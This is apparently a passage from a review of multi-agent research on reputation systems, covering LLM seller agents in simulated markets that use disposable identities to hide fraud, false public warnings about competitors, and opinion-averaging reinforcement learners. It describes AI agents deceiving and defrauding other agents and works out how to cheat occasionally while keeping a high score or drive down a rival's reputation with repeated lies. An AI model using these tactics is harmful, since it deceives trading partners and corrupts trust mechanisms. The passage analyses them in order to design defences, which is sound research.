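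The sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system to advertise poor goods as good ones. Deception fell when sellers could stake a deposit on a claim. Any buyer could then pay a fee to challenge the claim and receive the deposit if it was false. This would also give A some protection against a hostile buyer. An honest seller loses nothing to a false challenge, because it fails the check, but the buyer can still leave a thumbs-down.

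In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) studied a seller that manipulates its own reputation. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 steps. A single deceiver controlled K of the seller identities and sold poor cars as good ones. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive, and only buyers who had bought from it could vote. When the reputation of one of the deceiver's identities fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that identity with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8.

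With three false identities, the deceiver took under 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10–17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers also became more cautious, and bids fell from about ten per step to six, so honest sellers probably lost sales even though nobody had attacked their ratings. The honest sellers' reputations stayed nearly perfect while the deceiver's fell to 0.4–0.5, but ordinary buyers didn't use this difference systematically. Buyers instructed to compare price, description and reputation cut the deceiver's share by roughly 30% when it had six identities.

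The deceiver had no buyer accounts, so it could not vote against competitors. If it had controlled some, the rule that voters must first buy would have been a weak defence. A car in mint condition is worth $50,000 to a buyer and sells for $42,500 to $50,000, so a hostile buyer could buy one without losing money and still vote the seller down. Listings show reputations, so the buyer could easily target the highest-rated sellers. Three such votes out of ten would lower a perfect seller's reputation to 0.7, below that of a fraudster's new identity. The damage would still be small as long as buyers gave ratings little weight.

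*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Making a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit it needed added 3, so an agent that made two units and traded both gained 4 per round. An agent could also accept a trade and keep both sides' goods. Agents could send public messages about their competitors under their own names, including false warnings.

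One of the eight versions also had an official score. After each trade, the new score was 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent had delivered. False warnings can't change this score, so traders can check what they hear about A against it. But an agent that cheats in one trade out of ten averages about 0.9 in the long run, so E could rob A now and then and still look dependable.

Ng and Shen found that mediation worked best of the eight versions. Traders could let a neutral program carry out the exchange under rules they had voted on. The researchers then rewrote the instructions of hostile agents six times to find the most damaging attack on this version. The most damaging one cut honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, and the market kept working. Mediation reduces the value of gossip because a trader that uses it needs to trust its partner less. The 13.3% loss is therefore weak evidence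 of how much harm false warnings would do in a market that relied on reputation. The hostile agents were also trying to disrupt the whole market rather than pull down its leader.

### Opinions that spread through a network

In ALIGN, every message reaches everyone at once. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) examines opinions that spread only among nearby agents in a network that keeps changing. These agents are reinforcement learners, not language models, and they assess each other by fixed rules. When an agent sees another do something helpful, it moves its opinion of that agent towards +1, and when it sees something harmful, towards −1. At each step, it replaces its opinions with the average of those held by all agents within a certain distance. An agent's reputation is the group's recent average opinion of it, which is added to the reward the agent learns from.

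In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents in changing groups of five, the agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputation and in almost none without it. How far opinions spread made little difference, probably because each agent saw four others act in every round and soon had first-hand knowledge of most of the others.

The distance over which agents shared opinions mattered more in a version of the Harvest orchard game with ten agents. The agents collected an average of over 110 apples each with reputation and about 50 without it. The total was highest when opinions reached everyone, but agents then shared the apples less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation had nowhere to repair it, because every other agent knew to fire at it with the beam that removes its target from the game for a while. Firing at an agent with a negative reputation did not harm the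 shooter's own reputation. Sharing opinions only locally kept most of the gains without the extra inequality.

All agents in these experiments pass on their true opinions, and Wu and Silva list false assessments of competitors as a question for further work. The averaging rule suggests how such an attack would go. Suppose opinions reach everyone, all nine other agents rate A at 0.5, and E starts reporting −1 at every step. If nobody sees A do anything new, the honest agents' opinion x becomes (8x − 1)/9 at each step. It falls to 0.33, 0.19 and 0.05, then turns negative at the fourth step. In a neighbourhood of three that includes E, it turns negative in two steps, though the damage stays local at first.

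Averaging dilutes a lie that E tells once, but a lie that E keeps repeating gains weight at every step. The honest agents also lose track of the lie's source, because they pass on the lowered average as their own opinion. New observations of A's good behaviour would raise opinions of A again, so A would be safest where many agents could observe it directly.
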